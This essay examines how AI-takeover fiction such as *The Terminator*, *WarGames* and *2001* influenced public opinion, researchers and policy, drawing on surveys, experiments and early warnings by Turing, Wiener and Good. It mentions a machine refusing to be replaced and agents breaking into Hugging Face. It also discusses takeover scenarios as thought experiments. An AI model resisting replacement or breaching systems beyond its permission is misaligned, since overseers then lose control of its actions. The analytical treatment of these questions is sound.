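The average American ticket cost about $1.30 in 1968 and about $3.35 in 1984, so *2001* had a larger audience than a film with the same takings in 1984. At the prices of the time, *WarGames* sold roughly 25 million tickets and *The Terminator* roughly 11 million. Even if nobody went twice, fewer than one person in twenty in the two countries saw *The Terminator* in its first run. Most people who know about Skynet must have learned of it some other way, perhaps on video or television, from friends, or through the sequels, the first of which took about $205 million in 1991.

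Few people saw the film of *Colossus* in 1970, but writers on AI, such as Keith Roysdon, now cite it often. This may be partly because it spends far longer than *The Terminator* on how people hand over command, which makes it more useful to anyone writing an argument. It still mainly influences people who write about AI, a much smaller group than the public that knows the Terminator.

Several phrases from these films entered common speech. In 2005 the American Film Institute ranked "I'll be back" 37th among the hundred greatest film quotations, and Bowman's request that HAL open the pod bay doors 78th. Apple gave Siri joke replies to that request. People use "Skynet" for almost any AI system they find sinister. Hardly any of these phrases explain how people lose control. "I'll be back," for example, is what the Terminator tells a police sergeant before driving a car into the station. WOPR's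 closing remark does contain an argument, but the argument is about nuclear war.

### Polls and newspapers before ChatGPT

The best-known research on opinion was done before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and much of the public began to use an AI system that could hold a conversation. The people studied had mostly seen such machines in films and the news.

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) comes closest to measuring knowledge, expectation and fear separately. The researchers surveyed 1,078 people in Britain, weighted to represent the population, and showed those who had heard of AI eight statements about what it might do, one for each of the four hopes and four fears into which Dihal sorts stories about AI. They asked whether people had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, whether it was likely to come true, and whether it made them excited or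 concerned. The answers to these questions diverge, as four of the eight statements show.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Thought it likely | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace the need for humans | 55% | 35% | 51% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 30% | 45% |
| Strengthen military power with smarter weapons | 30% | 42% | 34% |
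| Please people so well that they prefer AI to human company | 20% | 18% | 51% |

Half of the respondents were worried that people might come to prefer AI to one another, though only a fifth had heard the idea, so people can fear something they have not learned to fear from films. Respondents thought smarter weapons were the most likely of the four prospects but were least concerned about them. Computers becoming more powerful than people concerned 45% of respondents, while 30% thought it likely, so at least 15% were worried about something they did not think likely.

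Two of the ideas, over-reliance on machines and a preference for artificial company, resemble Vashti's world, and both worried more people than the idea closest to *Colossus*. Forster's story can hardly be the reason, because so few people have read it. Cave and colleagues also admit that they muddled the over-reliance statement by including relationships along with jobs. The statement about powerful computers does not mention revolt or loss of control, so some of the 30% may have imagined only a computer that is better than people at most tasks.

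When 622 of the respondents described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. But a quarter mentioned robots, which Cave and colleagues think may be partly due to films.

In February 2016 CBS News and *Vanity Fair* polled 1,021 American adults by telephone (CBS News, *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll*, 2016). As the best film about AI, 27% chose *I, Robot*, a 2004 film that takes its title from Asimov's book, 18% chose *The Terminator* and 2% chose *Metropolis*. One in five had seen none of the seven films listed. Later writers, including Kelley, Yang and colleagues in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), have sometimes used this figure to measure how many people have seen AI films. It is a rough measure, since it shows only that about four in five had seen at least one of the seven.

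Some answers to the same poll resemble the stories' plots. Two-thirds of respondents thought every device with AI should have an off button, and another 15% thought this pointless because the machines would turn themselves back on, a view that fits the stories of Colossus and the M-5. But about two in three thought human intelligence a greater threat to humanity than artificial intelligence, while 30% thought the reverse. The published results don't compare people who had seen the films with people who hadn't, so they don't show whether any of these opinions are linked to the films.

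Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots from *The New York Times* between 1986 and 2016, and paid three people to label the hopes and fears in each. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from the 1980s to the last years of the period, but optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout.

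The tripling rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a paragraph counted if just one of the three readers saw the fear in it. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in comments on the website Reddit between 2010 and 2015, so it probably wasn't a quirk of one newspaper. The timing makes it hard to attribute the rise directly to the films. The newspaper's coverage linked AI to science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, well before fear of losing control became common. AI coverage began to climb in late 2009, after new methods had started to succeed and computer scientists had met to discuss the risks. Fiction may still have contributed, since new *Terminator* films came out in 2003, 2009 and 2015. Journalists may also have used Skynet to explain what worried the scientists.

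People's first thoughts about AI are another measure of how well they know the stories. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults for theirs (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 11% named science fiction. Thirty-five people, fewer than 2%, mentioned the Terminator or Skynet, and ten mentioned HAL or *2001*. More than 500 simply mentioned robots. Another 56 mentioned the end of the world or a takeover, without necessarily naming a film.

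People who often watched science fiction were more likely to name a film, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger out of control. Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict whether their support for AI had risen or fallen. Frequent viewers who also followed technology news tended to become more favourable, while those who often talked about technology tended to become less favourable. These patterns are small, and the second could arise because conversation brings out the alarming side of the films or because worried people talk more.

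### Experiments with killer robots and pictures of Skynet

Surveys can't separate the effect of films from the tastes of the people who watch them. In an experiment published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested a narrower question, whether science fiction turns people against weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting the *Terminator* films. As Young and Carpenter explain on the political science site Good Authority, they asked 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen. Half answered before the questions about weapons, so that films would be on their minds, and half afterwards.

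The phrase "killer robots" did not change people's views, and reminding them of films had no effect in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and answering the film questions first strengthened opposition only among the keenest fans. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

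Young and Carpenter conclude that most opposition comes from worries about the weapons themselves. They randomly assigned the phrase and the reminder of films, so their evidence on those effects is good. Their evidence on the effect of watching the films is weaker, because fans may have opposed the weapons for other reasons. Still, it is hard to see why a reminder of films would strengthen fans' opposition unless they were drawing on the films in some way.

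*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on how pictures affect support for AI. The same 1,936 Americans saw either no picture, products such as Amazon's Echo, friendly robots, or a panel of film villains with Skynet's logo, a Terminator and Ultron, from a 2015 superhero film. Some also read a sentence about AI's benefits, a sentence saying it could end humanity, or both. The villains alone had no effect. Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the villains with the sentence about the end of humanity, and highest (2.70) among those who saw the household products with the sentence about benefits. The experiment suggests that an image from a film can strengthen somebody else's argument, but the effect was small and the researchers measured it immediately, so it may not have lasted.

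*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 1,222 Americans, found that people who thought films and games depicted AI realistically were more likely to expect apocalyptic robots. The films and games may have persuaded them, but people who already expected robots to destroy the world would also be likely to find such stories realistic.

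In experiments, fiction can change political attitudes, though not always in the expected direction. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments with dystopian stories that were not about AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics or their sense that they could affect it. If stories about machines have a similar effect, asking people whether they support AI might miss the main change.

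### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Since ChatGPT's release, many more people have had some direct experience of AI to compare with the films. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI, whether or not it was probable, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

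Fifty of the sixty students interviewed brought up science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. *The Terminator* was often the first thing they thought of when imagining a bad future. Their ideas of a good future were vaguer and tended to involve robots doing the washing-up. Most students thought the films exaggerated a real problem, and that anything as extreme as their plots was a century or two away. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic. Students in the later interviews drew less on films and more on their own use of AI.

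This is the clearest evidence that the same person can know the story without expecting it to come true. It also makes the contrast with Brewer's survey, in which one American in nine named science fiction, less puzzling. People answer quickly when asked for the first thing that comes to mind, but they look for a plot when asked to spend half an hour or more describing the worst future they can imagine. The students were young, urban and educated, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

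Surveys of adults have found similar views. In a national American poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI, with worries about work, politics, the military and data centres. In the same month, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reported on an online study in which most people were fairly optimistic and disagreed with extreme negative statements. The two results are compatible if many people worry about AI's effect on jobs and politics but don't expect it to destroy humanity.

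Campaigners have found the same thing when they try to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which warnings about human extinction performed worst in every demographic group, and warnings about jobs and children performed best. This is evidence about what moves people to act, not about what they believe. People may think a takeover is possible and still not see how they could help prevent it. In the British survey, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops.

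The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 participants, described in Neuroscience News, to test whether talk of AI doom distracts people from present harms such as bias. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it without reducing their concern about present harms, which still worried them more. The experiments used news headlines rather than fiction, but they show that reading about a danger can raise concern about it, at least for a short time.

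The most recent evidence concerns a real event. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious tested messages about AI on groups of conservative and liberal Americans. The first script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Instead of these warnings, the second script described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that the first groups had dismissed as conjecture now seemed plausible.

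Participants in the second round also started naming films and programmes, including *2001*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Little can be concluded from this because, as Engagious points out, the new script said that the risks sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. The two rounds also used different scripts, no sample sizes were reported, and the consultants were looking for messages that would win support for regulation. Still, the order of events is suggestive. The participants presumably already knew the films during the first round, but that had not made the danger believable. A news story did, and the films then gave them something to compare it with.

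The consultants also tried the argument that AI is making people stupider, which is close to Forster's. It did badly because people who used AI thought, as Vashti would have, that it wasn't happening to them, though they worried about children.

### Why cause is so hard to establish

Most of these studies would miss a large effect of fiction if there were one, because they compare viewers with non-viewers, and the non-viewers have been influenced too. One of the Budapest students said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If a story spreads through jokes, headlines and conversation, people who never saw it may know it almost as well as people who did. The difference between the two groups will then be close to zero, however much the story has changed the country as a whole.

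Experiments have a related limit. All the participants, whether or not they saw the picture of Skynet, had lived for years in a society full of such pictures. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one more reminder, which is likely to be small. Their first encounter with such a picture, perhaps at the age of ten, may have had a larger effect.

The choice of question also limits what these studies can show. Brewer, Bingaman and their colleagues measured support for developing, funding or banning AI, and Young and Carpenter measured views on weapons, but neither group asked how likely a takeover is. Someone who leaves the cinema thinking a takeover more likely may still want more public money for AI research, perhaps to make it safer. On the first measure, that person would count as a supporter whom the film had failed to frighten.

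A better study would assign people at random to watch a whole film, ask them separately how likely they think a machine takeover is and how much they fear one, and ask again some months later. A little-known film would help. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* might do, since it did so badly in 1970 that most people today have never seen it, though they will have come across its plot elsewhere.

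## What scientists and governments took from the stories

A few scientists and officials named the stories they were thinking of, so a story's influence on them is easier to check than its influence on the public, which goes unrecorded. But naming a story doesn't prove that it taught them anything. A scientist may cite a novel for an idea he already had, and a president may ask about a film while his staff are working on the same problem.

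### Turing and Wiener on Butler

In about 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a talk on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) disputed the common claim that nobody can make a machine that thinks for them. He proposed a machine that would learn from experience, with two keys that a teacher could press to represent pleasure and pain. He thought that once the method worked, machines would soon surpass people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and said that Butler describes this in *Erewhon*.

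Turing certainly knew *Erewhon*, because the bibliography of his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* lists its three chapters on machines. In Butler's book, machines gain power because manufacturers who refuse them go out of business, and the machines needn't be clever. Turing's machines gain it by becoming more intelligent than people, and he leaves commerce out. He seems to have taken the conclusion from Butler and the reasons from his own work on computers. In a 1951 BBC talk, he suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Butler's professor would probably have rejected this remedy, since he thought people would starve without their machines.

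Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) also defended Butler's prediction. He wrote that people dismissed it because they assumed a machine could produce only what someone had put into it. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) and, after ten to twenty hours of practice, could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but thought this might come too late to prevent a disaster.

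Wiener used old tales of magic to explain what could go wrong. A sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water, can't stop it, and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener also counts the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill whoever frees him as a case of literal-minded magic, but this is a poor example, since the genie isn't misreading anybody's wish. The other two fit well with Wiener's warning that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

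Wiener's argument works without the tales. A factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned from war games when to launch nuclear weapons could win "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country it was defending. WOPR makes a very similar mistake in *WarGames*, released 23 years later. The tales helped Wiener explain the danger quickly to readers who already knew them, but there is little sign that they helped him find it. Writers on alignment still use old tales to explain the danger. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who quotes Wiener's warning in *Human Compatible* (2019), names the problem after King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

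Wiener also saw the contradiction that ruins the managers in *R.U.R.*, though he doesn't mention the play. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but he thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible. For example, he thought a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have directed his master.

### Good's remark and the advisers on 2001

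The statistician I. J. Good worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper that some catalogues date to 1966, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design still better ones, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

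Good's wording leaves unclear whether "this point" means the whole argument or only the condition about control. His example concerns the explosion. In a story he doesn't name, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. But Good (1962) had already written, without mentioning a story, that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one. He may have taken the idea from fiction and not credited it the first time, or he may have thought of it himself and later found a story that matched.

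Good had recognised the danger before 1965. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted that an explosion of machine design could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Williamson's humanoids already had that aim in 1947, written on their name plates. Good's advice would have been safer if he had also said what machines should do when serving people conflicts with obeying them.

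As Good said, scientists seldom discussed the subject, but he and Wiener were not the only ones interested in it. In December 1962 the magazine *Computers and Automation* printed *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of computers in fiction by Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College. Ascher (1962) valued the stories more for their concern with the social and moral effects of inventions than for their pictures of future computers.

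Good and Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, so in this case the scientists influenced the fiction. Minsky told David Stork, in an interview for the book *HAL's Legacy* (1997), that Kubrick had shown him a set for the inside of HAL covered in coloured labels. Minsky told Kubrick that a real computer would probably consist of plain black boxes, since it could identify them by their signals, and Kubrick had the set rebuilt. Kubrick wouldn't tell him what HAL was going to do. Accounts of Good's advice contain little more than the fact that he was a consultant on supercomputers.

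The advice therefore seems to have made HAL look plausible without supplying its reasons for killing the crew, so it would be a mistake to treat HAL's mutiny as Minsky's or Good's forecast. Arthur C. Clarke's novel also uses the two scientists to explain why HAL is opaque. In it, they show in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains by a process that resembles the development of a human brain, and nobody can know exactly how any particular brain works. Developers of language models face much the same difficulty, so this is one of the better guesses in the book, though Clarke included it for the plot and did not argue for it.

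### What researchers read and cite

*What AI Researchers Read* (2022), by Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard, draws on interviews with AI researchers about their reading and how it affected them. The interviewees connected stories with their choice of career, their thinking about ethics and the way they explained their work to the public. Interviews can reveal influences that never appear in scientific papers, but people explaining a career decision years later may give a favourite book too much credit, and a small group of volunteers can't show how common the experience is.

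Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, searched 5,812 papers from CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, for six ways of writing "science fiction". They found the term in 83 papers and read how each one used it. In 31 the mention was trivial, such as a film-recommendation system listing science fiction as a genre. Of the other 52, only 21 named a particular work or author, and ten were about robots or AI.

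Fewer than one paper in a hundred discussed science fiction meaningfully. Some borrowings were substantial, though. Elmqvist and co-authors took the idea of displaying distant parts of a large image together from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, where spaceships travel by folding space. Takayama and co-authors took the title of a 2009 paper on how people react when a robot disagrees with them from HAL's refusal to open the doors. HAL was a memorable example, but the researchers could have run the same study without it.

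The search would have missed any paper that mentioned the Terminator without the words "science fiction", and any researcher who borrowed an idea without saying so. Jordan and colleagues suspect that the citations are a small part of the real influence. They may be right, and the interviews also suggest this, but neither study can measure influence that nobody wrote down. Thirty-seven of the 52 papers date from 2010 or later, which could reflect the growth of the conference as much as a growing interest in fiction.

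### Reagan's question about WarGames

In government, the best-documented case is Ronald Reagan's question about *WarGames*. The journalist Fred Kaplan opens *Dark Territory* (2016), his history of cyber war, with an account of it based on interviews with participants and papers in the Reagan Library.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1967 | Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, warns that outsiders could break into shared computer networks |
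| November 1977 | President Jimmy Carter's directive PD/NSC-24 sets a policy for protecting telecommunications |
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* at Camp David, the day after it opens |
| 8 June 1983 | Reagan asks General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether such a thing could really happen |
| A week later | Vessey answers that "the problem is much worse than you think" |
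| 29 August 1983 | A working group meets for the first time to rewrite the 1977 directive |
| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs its replacement, NSDD-145 |

Reagan asked his question at a meeting with cabinet members and sixteen members of Congress about a new missile and arms talks. He put down his cards and told them the plot. An earlier account, the Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991), puts the meeting two days after he saw the film instead of four, and mentions only the congressmen. It quotes Reagan marvelling that the boy "had tied into NORAD!" but doesn't include the question to Vessey. Kaplan gives a fuller account of the question and answer, and says Donald Latham supplied Vessey's reply. Latham was a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He then took charge of drafting NSDD-145.

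The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) covers computers as well as telecommunications. In it, Reagan orders agencies to protect systems that handle classified or sensitive information, and puts the NSA's director in charge of security standards. The stated reasons are the rapid spread of electronics and the threat from foreign spies, terrorists and criminals. The directive doesn't mention *WarGames*, but presidents don't usually cite films in security directives, so this is weak evidence that the film had no influence.

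An early draft in the CIA's files, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), is better evidence of what was already under way. In an attached note, an official describes the work as a revision of the 1977 directive and warns that including computers "significantly changes the scope" and that the NSA's planned role is controversial. Officials were therefore replacing an existing policy, and the new part, computers, was what Reagan had asked about. The working group met less than twelve weeks after his question.

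That timing supports Kaplan's view that the question set off the work, but officials had other reasons to act. Kaplan himself reports that the NSA had created a Computer Security Center before Reagan took office, after its analysts realised that the Soviet Union could do to American systems whatever they were doing to Soviet ones. In the summer of 1983 the press also reported that the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee, had broken into computers at several institutions, including the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Officials already knew of the problem, but the film probably made the revision more urgent and helped to bring computers into it.

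Much of the knowledge passed from experts to filmmakers. Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who wrote the screenplay of *WarGames*, doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by telephone, so they asked Ware, who had helped design NORAD's software. He told them that some officers left a line open so that they could work from home at weekends. In 1967 the chief scientist of ARPANET, the Pentagon's early computer network, had begged his superior not to burden the project with Ware's security concerns. In 1983 the film brought the same concerns to President Reagan. The screening depended on the chance that Lasker's parents were old friends of the Reagans. Lasker tells the story in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*.

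### The part of the film that policy left out

NSDD-145 deals with people who break into computers. It says nothing about computers that decide when to launch missiles, which is the subject of the opening scenes of WarGames and the reason WOPR is dangerous. The screenwriters took that danger seriously. Lasker recalls that General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, told them the Defense Department kept pressing him to get people out of the loop to move faster. David Scott Lewis, a hacker and a model for the film's hero, says in the same oral history that the film led officials to put more people in the loop, but the directive offers no support for this.

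Mark Weinberg, a White House press aide who watched *WarGames* with Reagan, thinks that it strengthened the President's wish to be rid of nuclear weapons, but he denies that films changed Reagan's policy. He says Reagan had formed his views on nuclear weapons long before and watched films to be entertained. As a loyal aide, Weinberg had reason to resist the idea that Hollywood shaped policy, but nothing in Kaplan's account contradicts him on this point. *WarGames* influenced policy much more through its story of a teenager breaking into a computer by telephone than through its story of machine takeover.

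Even the policy on computer security didn't last in its original form. Civil-liberties advocates objected to giving the NSA authority over computers inside the United States, and Congress passed a bill by Representative Jack Brooks that took much of that authority away. In July 1990 the White House's *National Security Directive 42* (1990) replaced Reagan's NSDD-145. The committee set up by NSDD-145, the NTISSC, did form, contrary to MEL Magazine's account, and it issued advice on the security of office computers in *NTISSAM COMPUSEC/1-87* (1987).

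The film's effect on Congress is clearer. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, points out in the oral history that committees watched clips from *WarGames* while they considered the first federal laws against hacking, which Congress passed in 1984. Lawmakers used the film to show one another what the crime looked like. They also knew about the Milwaukee break-ins, so the film may have helped to explain a law they would have wanted anyway.

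### Skynet in a debate about state laws

In 2025 *The Terminator* came up in a dispute over who should regulate AI. The House of Representatives had passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, had voted for the bill and then said she hadn't known about the clause. In June she said that she was not voting for "the development of Skynet". On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

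Greene named the film, so the borrowing is certain, but it probably had little effect on the result. Her main argument was that Washington should not override the states, and the clause had many other opponents, including state governors and campaigners for children's safety online, who objected for reasons unrelated to Skynet. The reference conveyed her alarm but gave no reason for it. It also fit her argument poorly, because Skynet belongs to the American military, and a state law on AI would hardly have stopped the Pentagon from building it.

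## Whether such stories are evidence about real machines

Someone who says that AI is dangerous because of what Skynet did is relying on fictional evidence, treating events in a story as if they showed what would happen in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, named the mistake in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he complained that people answered with the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI.

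### The case against fictional evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Smoke is evidence of fire because smoke is much less common when nothing is burning. James Cameron based *The Terminator* on a fever dream he had in Rome, and he would have made it whether or not computers will ever turn on their makers, so the film is not evidence about whether they will.

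Yudkowsky argues that even the most careful science fiction writer is a storyteller first, and picks events because they make a story. A forecaster can say "I don't know" or give three outcomes with a probability for each, but a novelist has to choose one, and so presents a wild guess as confidently as a well-founded one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%.

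Every added detail also makes a story less likely to come true. If a plot needs five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has about a 17% chance. Readers, however, tend to feel that added detail makes a story more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although its scenario could not happen without the first group's.

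It is less certain that films make people expect their plots to come true. Yudkowsky himself notes that *Terminator* fans didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, and the students interviewed in Budapest mostly thought the films exaggerated. He thinks viewers treat a film more like a historical case from another planet, which they reason from without believing it happened here.

He argues that the harm comes earlier, when people choose which possibilities to discuss. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities still open. Singling out the plot of *The Matrix* from everything AI might do could take 98 bits, and a handful more would then make it nearly certain. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped gathering almost all the evidence needed. The question also shifts attention from how different kinds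 of AI might behave to who would win a war between people and robots.

Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. When someone cited a character's limited abilities in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't help much, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was treating a fictional person's performance as evidence. He allows that Vinge's choice might deserve some weight as the opinion of someone who had thought about the subject. The same goes for HAL, Arthur C. Clarke's opaque computer, since Clarke's co-writer Kubrick had consulted Good and Minsky. The evidence is then what Clarke believed and why, and HAL's conduct adds nothing to it.

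### Good-story bias

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) describes a more specific distortion, which he calls good-story bias. If films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, as he supposes, people will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. He asks when his readers last saw a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct, without warning or a successor.

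Most of the famous works are biased toward human-like machines, because audiences need somebody to watch. HAL has a gentle voice and a red eye, Colossus gets a voice partway through the film, and Rotwang's robot has Maria's face. Many real systems have neither a voice nor a face. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) contrasts the human-like machines of popular stories with AI that helps doctors detect breast cancer or speeds up the emergency services' response to floods.

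Stories also tend to place the takeover at a single moment. Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning, and Čapek's robots rise when the leaflets arrive. A gradual loss of influence over decades, of the kind Kulveit and co-authors describe, would be very hard to film. Somebody can usually still fight back, too. Sarah Connor survives, and Bowman gets back into his ship because HAL can't keep him out of the emergency airlock. A machine much more capable than its opponents would be unlikely to leave such an opening, but without one the film would end too soon.

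Forster's Machine has no face, and Asimov's Machines take power without a fight. But Forster's story had few readers for half a century, and Asimov's Machines are far less famous than his Three Laws. The bias toward drama may therefore operate twice, first when authors choose plots and again when the public remembers some stories and forgets others. Even Forster had the whole system collapse within Vashti's lifetime instead of declining for another thousand years.

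Correcting for the bias toward dramatic stories doesn't necessarily make AI look safer. Bostrom advises treating dramatic scenarios as less likely and boring ones as more likely, and he adds that the total risk might go up.

### What a story can prove

Galileo argued against the belief that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones by imagining a small stone tied to a large one. If the belief were true, the small stone would slow the large one down, but the pair would also fall faster than the large stone alone because it weighs more. The belief contradicts itself, and a reader can see this without doing an experiment. A story can work the same way, as a thought experiment whose steps a reader can check without believing that the events took place.

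Williamson's *With Folded Hands* describes humanoids that have a kind purpose and no faults, yet are a disaster. The story refutes the claim that such machines must be safe, because a single coherent counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what *must* happen. It does not matter that Williamson invented the humanoids, or that he partly had his mother in mind. The story would not refute the weaker claim that such machines are usually safe.

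Fiction can also expose gaps in general statements, because a story has to supply specific details. An official can promise that a human being will always approve a launch. *WarGames* shows a captain with a key, a telephone nobody answers and a deputy pointing a gun at him, and the promise looks less complete. This is perhaps the best reason to take such stories seriously, because planners who leave out these details may not notice that they matter.

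Plausible fiction is weaker evidence than a scientific discovery, because a discovery has to survive a test, while a plot only has to convince its readers, and the author can arrange events to make it work. Jones, for example, gave two rival computers the same goal because his plot needed it. The publisher's note for Dainton, Slocombe and Tanyi's *Minding the Future*, a collection on AI, philosophy and science fiction, therefore goes too far in calling scientific discovery and plausible fiction two sides of the same coin on the grounds that each needs an understanding of how the world works. A reader using a story as a thought experiment has to ask whether each step would still follow without the author's help.

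### Skynet as a worked example

In *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much*, the computer scientist Simon Thorne reduces the Terminator films to a simple idea, that people combine sensors, software and weapons and then shrink the human role. He finds real cases of this in 2026. In August, Ukraine's defence ministry said its forces use over 70 AI and computer-vision systems in strikes. Some of them let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut it off from its operator.

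His other case is about trust. According to a CNN investigation that Thorne describes, a US special operations analyst used a chatbot that spring to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when an official looked more closely and found the mistake.

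This case resembles the step in the film where people come to approve whatever the machine has picked out. Researchers could test that step by giving trained officers a set of reports with planted errors, telling them that a machine had written half of the reports, and counting how many errors they caught in ten minutes. If the officers caught just as many in both halves, that would be evidence against the step. The ship incident is weaker evidence than such a test, since it is one case and a person did catch the error. Thorne and his colleagues have found that non-specialists can't tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from real expertise, though intelligence officers are supposed to be specialists.

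Neither film explains what changes inside the computer when Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m., so there is nothing to test. The plot needs this step to turn a defence program into an enemy. Without it, the story still supports the conclusion that armed forces might kill a great many people, or start a war, because they trusted a mistaken machine, but it no longer supports the conclusion that a machine might try to exterminate humanity. Someone who cites Skynet as a warning about accidental war could therefore cite the ship instead, but someone who cites it as a warning about extinction is relying on the least supported step in the story.

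### Society as the machine

Some critics think the stories shouldn't be tested this way, because they were never forecasts. If *R.U.R.* is read as a play about labour, for example, its robots represent workers. Slocombe (2020), in *Machine Visions*, places stories about AI without a human body in a long tradition of describing society itself as a machine. He starts with Thomas Carlyle's essay "Signs of the Times" (1829), which complained that people had grown mechanical in their minds and feelings as well as in their work. He then follows the idea through the Machines in Forster's and Asimov's stories, Paul W. Fairman's novel *I, The Machine* (1968) and the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016). In his account, these works belong to a wider argument about the loss of autonomy and individuality.

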